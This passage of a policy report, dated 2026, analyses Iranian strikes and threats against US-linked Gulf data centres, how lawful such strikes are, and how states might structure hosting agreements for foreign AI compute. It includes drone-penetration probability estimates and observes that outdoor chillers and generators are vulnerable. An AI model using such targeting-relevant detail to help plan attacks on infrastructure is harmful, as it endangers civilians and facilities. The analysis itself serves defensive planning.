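The truce led to a June agreement to end the war, but the agreement soon collapsed. On 8 July the United States struck Iran, citing an attack on a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump suspended the ceasefire the same day, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Limited American strikes and a naval blockade of Iran continued into the autumn.

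The threats broadened in mid-October, when Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region could come under attack (Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026)). Iranian state television said explicitly that the danger would follow from further American aggression (Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026)). Later that month the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments and investors in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that help to attack Iran.

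In the latest threat, on 30 November, Rezaei told CNN that Iran could hit American-linked data centres in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes, and that this would set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

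Rezaei almost certainly exaggerated. About six analysts told CNN that a sustained campaign could seriously harm the Gulf economies but would leave the American economy largely unhurt (Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*). The six Gulf monarchies have about 115 data centres, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Still, a rival can use a sponsor's investment as leverage. Each new American campus in the Gulf gives Iran another valuable target to threaten when Washington considers bombing Iran, though this has not stopped the American strikes so far.

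### Why Iran chose data centres

RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two UAE sites. Iranian weapons had been fairly accurate elsewhere in the Gulf, and a data centre is a large target. Two direct hits on separate Amazon buildings are also unlikely to have been accidental.

RUSI offers three motives for the strikes. They damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, which penalises states that host American forces. They might disrupt military work or reveal something about it. They also interrupt daily life, so the war affects people far from any base. RUSI adds that hitting American companies may hurt the US stock market, which those companies have driven upwards.

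Iran most often justified the strikes by citing military use of the data centres, and this claim has some basis. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and identifying targets in Iran. Responsible Statecraft concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. The evidence doesn't establish this, because AWS has data centres on several continents and no public report places the targeting work in the UAE or Bahrain.

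RUSI doubts that Iran knew either. If it didn't, it could not have expected to weaken the American war effort by hitting these particular buildings. Iran's later explanations also vary. *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the IRGC called the Bahrain site the "digital eye" of the American command for the Middle East, but the IRGC also described the July attack as revenge for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Military use looks more like Iran's justification for the strikes than its main reason for them.

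The pattern of strikes on the first day fits an intent to cause disruption fairly well. AWS customers can survive the loss of one zone, so an attacker who knew how AWS works would have hit more than one. Iran may have planned this, or it may simply have sent drones at every Amazon address it had.

Closeness to American bases explains less. It may explain the first damage in Bahrain, if the drone was flying towards something else, but it can't easily explain two direct hits in the UAE. Closeness matters more for Stargate UAE. Stray drones and falling debris could damage a campus next to Al Dhafra even if Iran never aimed at it, although the base's air defences may also help protect it.

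The best supported motive is therefore to harm the Gulf states and American companies. Iran hit American data centres and left Chinese ones in the Gulf alone, although a strike on any foreign data centre would have damaged the region's reputation. Ghalibaf addressed his warning to investors and landlords. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran whom The New Arab interviewed, thinks Tehran also hopes that the technology companies will press Washington to keep their Gulf sites out of military work. If Iran did pick its targets mainly by the owner's nationality, a sponsor that bans military work from its site will lower the risk only a little.

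### The law on striking a dual-use data centre

A dual-use site serves both civilians and armed forces. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out rules for when a state may lawfully attack one. Iran and the United States signed the protocol without ratifying it, and Israel never signed it, but governments generally accept its basic rules as binding on everyone.

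Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify both conditions beforehand.

The proportionality rule prohibits attacking even a genuine military objective if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. RUSI describes the rule as requiring the benefit to exceed the harm, which is slightly stricter than the treaty.

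Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may target a data centre that an army owns and runs for its own use, but not one that hosts only banks and shops. The Amazon sites were somewhere between, and Iran's case for hitting them looks weak at each step. Iran probably did not know whether they held military work. Fars reported that the purpose of the Bahrain attack was "to identify the role" of such centres in supporting the enemy, which would mean Iran attacked before establishing that the site was a legitimate target. The military advantage was also doubtful, because cloud software can move to another data centre when one goes down, and the civilian harm was easy to foresee.

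Iran's Mehr News Agency argues that a data centre loses its immunity as a civilian facility if its computing serves both the economy and military purposes. That is partly right, since military use can turn a civilian building into a military objective. But the attacker still has to show that the particular building was used for military purposes and weigh the harm to civilians who depend on it.

Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each one's work runs, so an attacker who wanted to obey the law might be unable to. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of data, or a week without banking, counts as damage in the proportionality test or only as inconvenience. Soliman observes that neither international law nor corporate risk models yet adequately address such data centres, and that the legal debate assumes a combatant who cares about the law.

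An AI campus could be easier to attack lawfully than Amazon's sites were. If it trained models for choosing targets, or ran them for the sponsor's armed forces, it would contribute directly to military action, and it would have few civilian customers whose losses could make an attack disproportionate. The legal definition of a military objective also includes an object's "purpose", which covers its intended future use. A rival could therefore argue that a half-built campus was already a military objective if the sponsor had announced plans to use it for defence.

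### How many drones get through

According to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war by 6 May. Of these, 150 missiles (6.8%) and 253 drones (4.9%) hit something. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible" at present.

A 95% interception rate is impressive for a country that has to limit total damage, but less reassuring for the owner of one building. If Iran sends 20 drones at a site and each independently has a 4.9% chance of getting through, the defenders have about a 37% chance (0.951^20) of stopping all 20, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

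| Weapons fired at one site | At least one drone gets through | At least one missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 63% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |

The defenders would have to stop about 99.5% of drones to cut the risk posed by 20 drones to 10%, letting through roughly a tenth as many as they did in the spring.

The 63% figure assumes that every drone that got through hit its intended target, but Soliman's count includes drones that hit something else. If only half hit their intended target, the chance of a hit from 20 drones would fall to 39%. The figure also uses average rates for the whole war. A campus beside an air base may be better protected than a warehouse district, and defenders who run short of interceptors will do worse than they did in March.

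The weakest assumption is that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others', because drones in one raid face the same radar and crews. Suppose the defenders stop everything in nine raids out of ten, and in the tenth a fault lets about half the drones through. The average is still about 5%, but the chance of any hit in a given raid drops to about 10%. When a raid succeeds, about ten drones land instead of one. An attacker can also look for a weak moment and try again. If each drone independently had a 5% chance of getting through, three raids of 20 drones would have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

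One hit does not destroy a large campus, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Chillers and generators usually stand outside, where a small warhead can reach them.

### From cloud sites to a training campus

Amazon's sites served many customers, and the company had spare capacity elsewhere. A training campus has one main user and thousands of chips working on the same job, so losing the cooling in part of it may stop the whole training run. But a strike on one would not interrupt banking, and a developer that had copied its partly trained model home could resume the work if it had chips to spare. Iran would have little reason to hit such a campus if it wanted to disrupt daily life, but more reason if it wanted to impose costs.

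The war does not test the prediction that states will sabotage a bid for superintelligence, because Iran was retaliating. It also does not show whether a data centre can act as a tripwire that draws the United States into a conflict, since the United States was already fighting.

Iran published the location of the Stargate UAE AI campus in April and resumed its attacks in July, but there seem to be no reports of a hit on the campus by the end of November. The air defences around Al Dhafra may have protected it, or Iran may have seen little point in hitting a building with few chips in it. Iran may also have held back so that it could keep using the threat to bargain. If either of the last two explanations is right, the danger will grow as more chips are installed.

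### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. The original design put all 5 GW on a single site of 26 square kilometres. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead there with some added protection, and the rest to be spread across a network of sites around the country.

Spreading computing capacity across several sites limits the damage from each hit but does not reduce the number of hits. If Iran divided 20 drones among ten sites, it could still expect about one to get through, but that drone would threaten a tenth of the capacity instead of all of it. However, the defenders would have to guard ten sites, and a developer would find it harder to train one model across them.

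Officials are also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including military data. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Rock would stop a small drone, but the cooling equipment and power lines would still need to reach the surface.

Other measures include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. EnterpriseAM puts nets and jammers at the cheap end of the range and missile defences and underground halls at the expensive end. Soliman describes a choice between giving each campus its own air defences and relying on the national system that protects cities. He notes that defending a whole country usually costs more than defending a few points. A campus with its own interceptors would be safer, but in a war it would compete with hospitals and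 power stations for them.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the company continuously reviews the project's details. Nobody has published a final design or a cost.

### Whether the attacks frightened investors away

Soliman argues that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. He says the Gulf still has its money, energy and location, and that its reputation has survived earlier shocks, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. He concedes that none of those shocks involved sustained attacks on Gulf territory. He wrote in May, during the truce, and much of his argument depended on a lasting agreement between Washington and Tehran, which they have not reached.

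Evidence since then mostly supports him on projects already under way. In late October EnterpriseAM found that construction on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects had continued without broad stoppages. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new.

New commitments look less certain. Pure DC, a British developer, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion. Tahir Gok, a consultant on Middle Eastern data centres, said several developers' boards had become more cautious. Winter-Levy, who had already opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf before the war, thinks many companies are waiting to see what happens. Most of the American companies that EnterpriseAM approached would not comment.

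Responsible Statecraft asks whether the Gulf states brought the attacks on themselves by hosting American computing. It calls Washington's demand that G42 and Humain drop Chinese technology a loyalty test, and says Iran put G42 on its list because the company sided with the Americans. The list and Ghalibaf's warning support the claim that American links attract threats. Hosting American data centres gave Iran more targets in the Gulf, but it did not bring the war there. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019, years before the chip agreements, and Iran fired thousands of weapons at Gulf states that would have been targets anyway because of the American bases.

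Soliman could be right about the money even if the magazine is right about the targeting, because Gulf governments can keep paying for data centres that Iran keeps threatening. It is less certain that foreign customers will commit to using them. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware relayed in September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. OpenAI says it is making good progress there, and negotiations over a lease that size can be slow even in peacetime. Amazon, the one company whose data centres Iran has hit, plans to offer up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028.

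## Deciding which work to send and on what terms

Brookings thinks governments should decide which AI computing assets and work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than ask whether advanced AI computing can ever go abroad. It plans to publish a framework for this in stages into 2027. A sponsor that has to choose sooner can start with the type of work, because the same data center poses a modest risk when used to answer customers' questions and a serious one when used to train the sponsor's best model.

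### What each kind of work puts at risk

An attacker can destroy a foreign site, a thief can copy what it holds, and the host can cut it off. What the sponsor loses in each case depends on the work it sent there.

| Work | If an attacker destroys the site | If a thief copies its contents | If the host cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | The run stops, and the sponsor loses everything since the last copy it sent home | A rival gets the best model, perhaps before its release | The run waits for the host |
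| Research computing | Experiments stop, but most are small enough to move | A rival learns how to build the next model | Research slows until the work moves |
| Inference for users | Customers get slower service or none for a time | A rival gets a model that is already on sale | Customers lose service, including the host's own |
| Storage of weights | Nothing, if other copies exist | A rival gets the model | Nothing, if other copies exist |

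Training the most advanced ("frontier") models occupies one large cluster for months. According to Brookings, this concentration of value in a single facility is the main difference between AI sites and the telecommunications equipment that spies have always targeted.

Research computing covers the experiments that show developers how to build the next model. A theft from a research site could do more lasting harm than one from a training site, even though research looks safer because its jobs are smaller. A rival could learn from the stolen code and results how to train later models itself. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, as CNAS points out, so a research site may hold the weights of unreleased models. Brookings puts inference for research in the same high-risk group as training.

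Inference for users is the easiest work to send. Other sites can take over serving those users, and the sponsor can limit what a thief would gain by sending only models it has already released. Inference may also be the larger share of the work. Brookings cites an International Energy Agency report as finding that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". A 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear, since developers may respond to higher demand by training larger models.

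A sponsor has little reason to store unreleased weights abroad unless it fears losing its own territory. In that case, a foreign copy protects against destruction, but the copy could still be stolen.

These categories hold only if the work stays the same. An operator can switch chips from inference to training by changing the software, if a fast network links enough of them. A sponsor that wants to keep a foreign site on inference can build it as several smaller clusters without such a network, which would make a large training run there slow and conspicuous.

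### Losing 1 GW out of 5

Suppose a state has 5 GW of compute, with 1 GW at a campus abroad and the rest at twenty 200 MW sites at home. Halfway through a war, a missile strike destroys the campus. Replacing it would take two years, which is about the average time it takes to build an American site before chip installation begins.

If the campus served users, the state would lose 20% of its computing for two years. It could choose which 20% to give up, so it would probably move paying customers to the home sites and cut free services or low-priority work. Many users would notice, but no single project would depend on the campus.

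If the campus was training the state's next model, the share lost is still 20%, but the state also loses its progress on that model. Suppose the run needed three months on 1 GW and the strike came after two. No home site has more than a fifth of the campus's power, so starting again at one of them would take at least fifteen months, and the model would be at least fourteen months late.

Sending copies home regularly would change this. The remaining month of work would take five months on a 200 MW site, so the model would be four months late. That assumes the state can clear a site of other work.

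A delay of fourteen months is long in this field. CNAS reported in mid-2025 that the computing used to train notable models was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, competitors would be using nearly six times as much computing by the time the delayed model was finished. Better methods were also halving the computing needed for a model of given ability about every eight months, which would help the state a little, but its competitors would benefit too.

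The outcome depends mainly on the largest cluster at home. If the 4 GW at home included a second 1 GW campus, the state could move the training there and spread that campus's work over the smaller sites, and its loss would again be close to 20%. Linking five of the 200 MW sites might also recover much of the speed, but the state would have to build the fast connections in advance.

### Limits by share

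The United States briefly had a rule that limited how much computing its companies could put abroad. The Biden administration published it in January 2025 as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, a large middle group that included the UAE could buy limited quantities, and rivals such as China and Russia could not buy them.

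An American company that met the rule's security standards could build abroad without a licence for each shipment if it kept at least 50% of its AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and top-tier countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

The 7% limit would allow the state with 5 GW to put at most 350 MW in any one middle-tier country. A 1 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would be almost three times the limit, so the state would have to divide it among at least three middle-tier hosts. It could put the whole campus in Australia, which was in the top tier.

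Limiting the share of capacity a company may place abroad reduces the host's leverage and the damage from a single attack. It also rewards building at home, because the amount the company may place abroad grows with its total. But if a state had a 350 MW cluster abroad and only 200 MW at each home site, the foreign cluster would be its largest, so the state could stay within the limit and still lose a whole training run. A second limit, allowing no foreign cluster larger than the largest one at home, would fix this.

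Share limits also don't stop anyone from copying weights. The 2025 rule addressed this with separate security requirements for exporting weights. CNAS calls this the first attempt to regulate the flow of the most advanced AI software.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Poland's deputy prime minister had called his country's place in the middle group "incomprehensible", and Israel and India were unhappy with the same ranking. Oracle, now a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, had argued that the rule would help Chinese suppliers.

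Country-by-country deals replaced the 7% limit. According to CNAS, the UAE agreement requires G42 to build an equivalent facility in the United States for each one it builds at home. This allows half of the paired capacity to be in the Gulf, a much looser limit.

Much of the anger was about how countries were ranked. A sponsor would probably cause less offence if it kept a share limit for its own companies but did not publish a list of which allies it trusts. Hosts would still notice the limit when a company declined to build more.

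### Training with partners or at home

CNAS makes the best-developed case for building abroad. It argues that countries rarely replace their data centres, so whoever supplies the first ones gains lasting influence. It cites Huawei's telecommunications equipment as a warning, because the equipment spread before Western governments identified the risk. The British company BT expected to spend about $646 million removing it. CNAS therefore wants the United States to supply partners with "subfrontier" compute, meaning less than the most advanced training needs, while China still has too few chips to compete.

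CNAS would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, because such training can produce unexpected and dangerous abilities and it wants trusted governments to be the ones that discover them. If the United States runs short of electricity, CNAS proposes Australia, which has land, energy and political stability, and Britain, which has researchers and a government institute that tests advanced models. It cites a forecast that training a leading model could need 5 GW by 2030. Data centres in Virginia already wait four to seven years for a grid connection.

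The precedent for sending work to Australia is Pine Gap, a secret station in the desert that the United States and Australia established by treaty in 1966. The American government runs it with staff from both countries. Pine Gap is good evidence that Australia can be trusted with American secrets for decades, but poor evidence that it can supply a gigawatt, because an intelligence station uses little power and never competes with households for it.

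The case for training at home rests partly on speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI chip cluster known to be operating in Australia in 2026, and expected that its planned gigawatt-scale projects would at best match what the leaders had built years earlier. A training campus there would be far safer than one in Abu Dhabi but would probably open later than one in Texas. Training at home also means that the sponsor has only one government to persuade and one set of courts to deal with, and that no host country controls its power supply.

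Keeping training at home is the better choice while good domestic sites are available. Australia becomes attractive if a national moratorium or the queue for grid connections blocks those sites. For the Gulf, CNAS's division of the work looks sounder after the Iranian strikes than it did in July 2025. However, its safeguards were meant to stop theft and keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States, and they would not stop a drone attack.

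The definition of "subfrontier" also needs to change over time. A 1 GW campus matched the largest training clusters in March 2026 and might be ordinary by 2030. A sponsor can define the term as a fraction of its largest home cluster, such as a quarter, and update the figure every year.

### Two models for a host agreement

Estonia, which borders Russia, backs up vital government data in Luxembourg. Euronews (2019) described this "data embassy" as a room full of servers that would keep the state's core services running if an attacker wiped out the main servers. The backup was to hold ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the pensions register, according to GovInsider. Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021 (Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*).

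The two governments signed their agreement in June 2017. Luxembourg's government then put it to parliament as a bill, published with the agreement's full text in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017). A sponsor should also want its agreement to go before the legislature, since the Quebec Agreement failed partly because Congress did not know about it.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the government opened for comment in April 2025, goes much further. It would let foreign states and companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), by the law firm CMS, compares the three forms these could take. In a private hub, a foreign government hosts its own data. An extended hub belongs to a private operator that a foreign government vouches for. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-registered provider applies the law of its customers'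 home country to their data. Saudi Arabia had still not enacted the law in 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Saudi private hub | Saudi extended hub | Saudi virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Estonia | The foreign government | A private operator | An approved Saudi-registered provider |
| Whose law applies | International and EU law, then Luxembourg's | The foreign government's | The foreign government's | The customer's country, for customer data |
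| Immunity | Premises, equipment, data and communications | Also covers staff, as the two states agree | Unclear | None |
| Who can end it | Either state, with 24 months' notice | The Saudi Council of Ministers | The Saudi Council of Ministers | The Saudi Council of Ministers, with 120 days to leave |

The law firms disagree about which hubs the 120-day period covers. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* applies it to every kind of hub. Al Tamimi (2025), which summarises the draft article by article, applies it only to virtual hubs and leaves the other two kinds to the agreement between the governments. Al Tamimi's reading is more specific and probably right.

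Neither model was designed for a gigawatt campus. Estonia's data embassy stores the state's own records, while a campus would hold privately owned chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The extended hub is the closest match to Stargate UAE, but its immunities are the least clear.

### Owning the site and holding the keys

Luxembourg provides the space and Estonia owns the equipment inside it. An Estonian agency is responsible for security, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. In an equivalent arrangement for an AI campus, the host would own the building and power plant, and a company from the sponsor state would own and run the chips.

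This arrangement makes diversion harder. It also leaves the host with the property that nobody can move, so the host has more to lose if the project fails. The project can still fail if the host withholds electricity, water or visas. The sponsor's company bears the loss if someone seizes or bombs the chips. A host that paid for the chips would bear that loss instead, but would expect more control in return.

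Keeping the decryption keys at home protects the weights and customers' data from a seizure or a court order, but the sponsor has to decide how long each permission to load the weights lasts. A one-day permission would soon cut off a seized site, but a cable cut would also stop a site that hasn't been seized within a day, and Iran has threatened the region's cables. With a one-month permission, the site could keep running through a cable fault, but a host that seized it could use the model for up to a month. A few days seems reasonable for inference, since customers can move elsewhere.

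Keeping the encryption keys at home does not protect the weights if the host can read the weights while the chips are using them. It also makes a foreign backup useless if all the keys are there when the home country falls. Estonia prepared for the loss of its home territory, and its agreement allows it to encrypt its communications and send them by diplomatic courier. To keep a backup usable, a state could split the key among five of its embassies so that any three together could restore it.

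### Remote disabling

A right to shut the site down remotely reduces what a host would gain by seizing it and what a rival would gain by stealing its chips. The agreement should disclose this right, because a host that discovered a hidden switch would have good reason to distrust everything else. The Luxembourg agreement has no clause on remote shutdown.

Hosts have reason to resist giving a sponsor the power to shut a project down after the United States cut off Claude Fable 5 without warning in June 2026. They might accept it if the agreement named the events that allow a shutdown, such as a seizure, an expelled operator or a failed inspection. The sponsor could also promise not to use the power in a trade dispute. The sponsor would still decide alone whether one of those events had happened, so the host might want an arbitrator to rule within days and award damages for a wrongful shutdown.

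The clause fails if a host planning a seizure disconnects the site first, or if hackers take over the switch.

### Legal immunity

Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's premises without Estonia's approval, and the equipment is immune "from every form of legal process". But Luxembourg's law still applies where international and European law leave a gap, and Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the data centre was not legally an embassy. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, therefore overstated the agreement when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

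For a sponsor, immunity would mostly reduce the risk that a host court orders the operator to hand over weights or customer data. It works best with a right to arbitration, which Britain lacked at Abadan. If Estonia and Luxembourg cannot settle a dispute, each appoints an arbitrator, and those two choose a third from another country. If the appointments have not been made after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them. The arbitrators' ruling is final.

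A host could still bypass the protection. Luxembourg can presume Estonia's approval to enter in a fire or similar emergency, and a hostile host could falsely claim one. The agreement gives no immunity to staff, so police could arrest the engineers outside the building. Estonia must also use the premises only for their stated purpose, and a host could cite a similar clause if it learned that a commercial site was doing military work.

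The Saudi draft law gives the host broader grounds to withdraw. Its Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Immunity under that law would be reliable in an ordinary lawsuit but weak in a serious dispute between the two states.

### Air defence

Luxembourg must protect Estonia's premises as well as it protects its own. That is a sensible safeguard against break-ins in a peaceful country, but it would have given little protection in the Gulf in 2026, when Iran was hitting the host countries' own buildings.

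A useful clause would set out which interceptors and jammers cover the site, who pays for them, who commands them, and what happens when stocks run low. It could also require the host to share radar warnings with the operator. These terms reduce the chance that a small raid destroys the site, but in a war the host would still protect hospitals and power stations first.

The sponsor could supply its own interceptors and crews, but it would then have to negotiate a military base as well as a data centre. Brookings concludes that no agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety. A sponsor should therefore keep at home any work it can't risk losing.

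### Compensation

A compensation clause makes seizure more expensive for the host and gives the owner money to rebuild. The clause needs a formula for valuing the chips, because they lose value quickly and the two sides will disagree about their price after a dispute.

Suppose a 1 GW site costs $40 billion, of which $30 billion is computing equipment that lasts four years and $10 billion is buildings and power equipment that last twenty. If each part loses value evenly, the owner's claim would be $24 billion after two years and $8 billion after four, just before the owner replaced the chips. The formula would leave out the value of an unreleased model and the harm from falling behind, which may be larger.

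Payment terms matter as much as the total. Iran paid AIOC in ten yearly instalments without interest. At a 6% annual discount rate, those payments are worth about a quarter less than the same total paid at once, even if the first instalment comes after only a year. The sponsor should ask for interest, and for a deposit or other property within reach of its own courts.

The clause can fail if the host denies seizing anything or if the sponsor's own sanctions block the payment. It also would not cover a strike by a third country unless the host agreed to share that loss, and few insurers or governments would accept such an open-ended promise.

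### An exit plan

An exit plan reduces the host's leverage by shortening the time the sponsor would have to manage without the site. The notice period should be at least as long as it takes to replace the site. If a site takes two years to build and another year to fill, a sponsor with no spare capacity needs 36 months' notice. Estonia has 24 months' notice. A company with 120 days to leave would have no replacement running for about 20 months.

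The sponsor can shorten the gap by bringing the chips home. A 1 GW site might hold about 350,000 chips in 4,900 racks. At roughly 1.4 tonnes a rack, they would weigh 6,800 tonnes and fill about 70 cargo flights. The flights would fit into 120 days if the airport were open and the host let the racks leave, so the agreement should guarantee export permits, electricity and visas until the last rack has gone.

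At the costs used earlier, an empty 200 MW site to receive some of the chips would cost $1.2 billion to $3 billion, including its power equipment. Keeping it idle would cost $72 million to $180 million a year at 6%, before maintenance. That is too expensive for work that customers can do without for a few months, but it could be worth paying to protect a training run.

The plan should also set the order in which things leave. The operator can move current copies of the models within hours and cancel the site's keys immediately afterwards. Research and training should move next, then customers, and finally the racks. The longer the operator waits for ministers' permission, the more of the move the host can block.

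A plan to bring work home is most likely to fail in war, when airports close and the host may need the electricity. It may also fail if nobody has tested it. The operator could test it once a year by moving a real workload home without warning its staff and recording how many hours the service was down.
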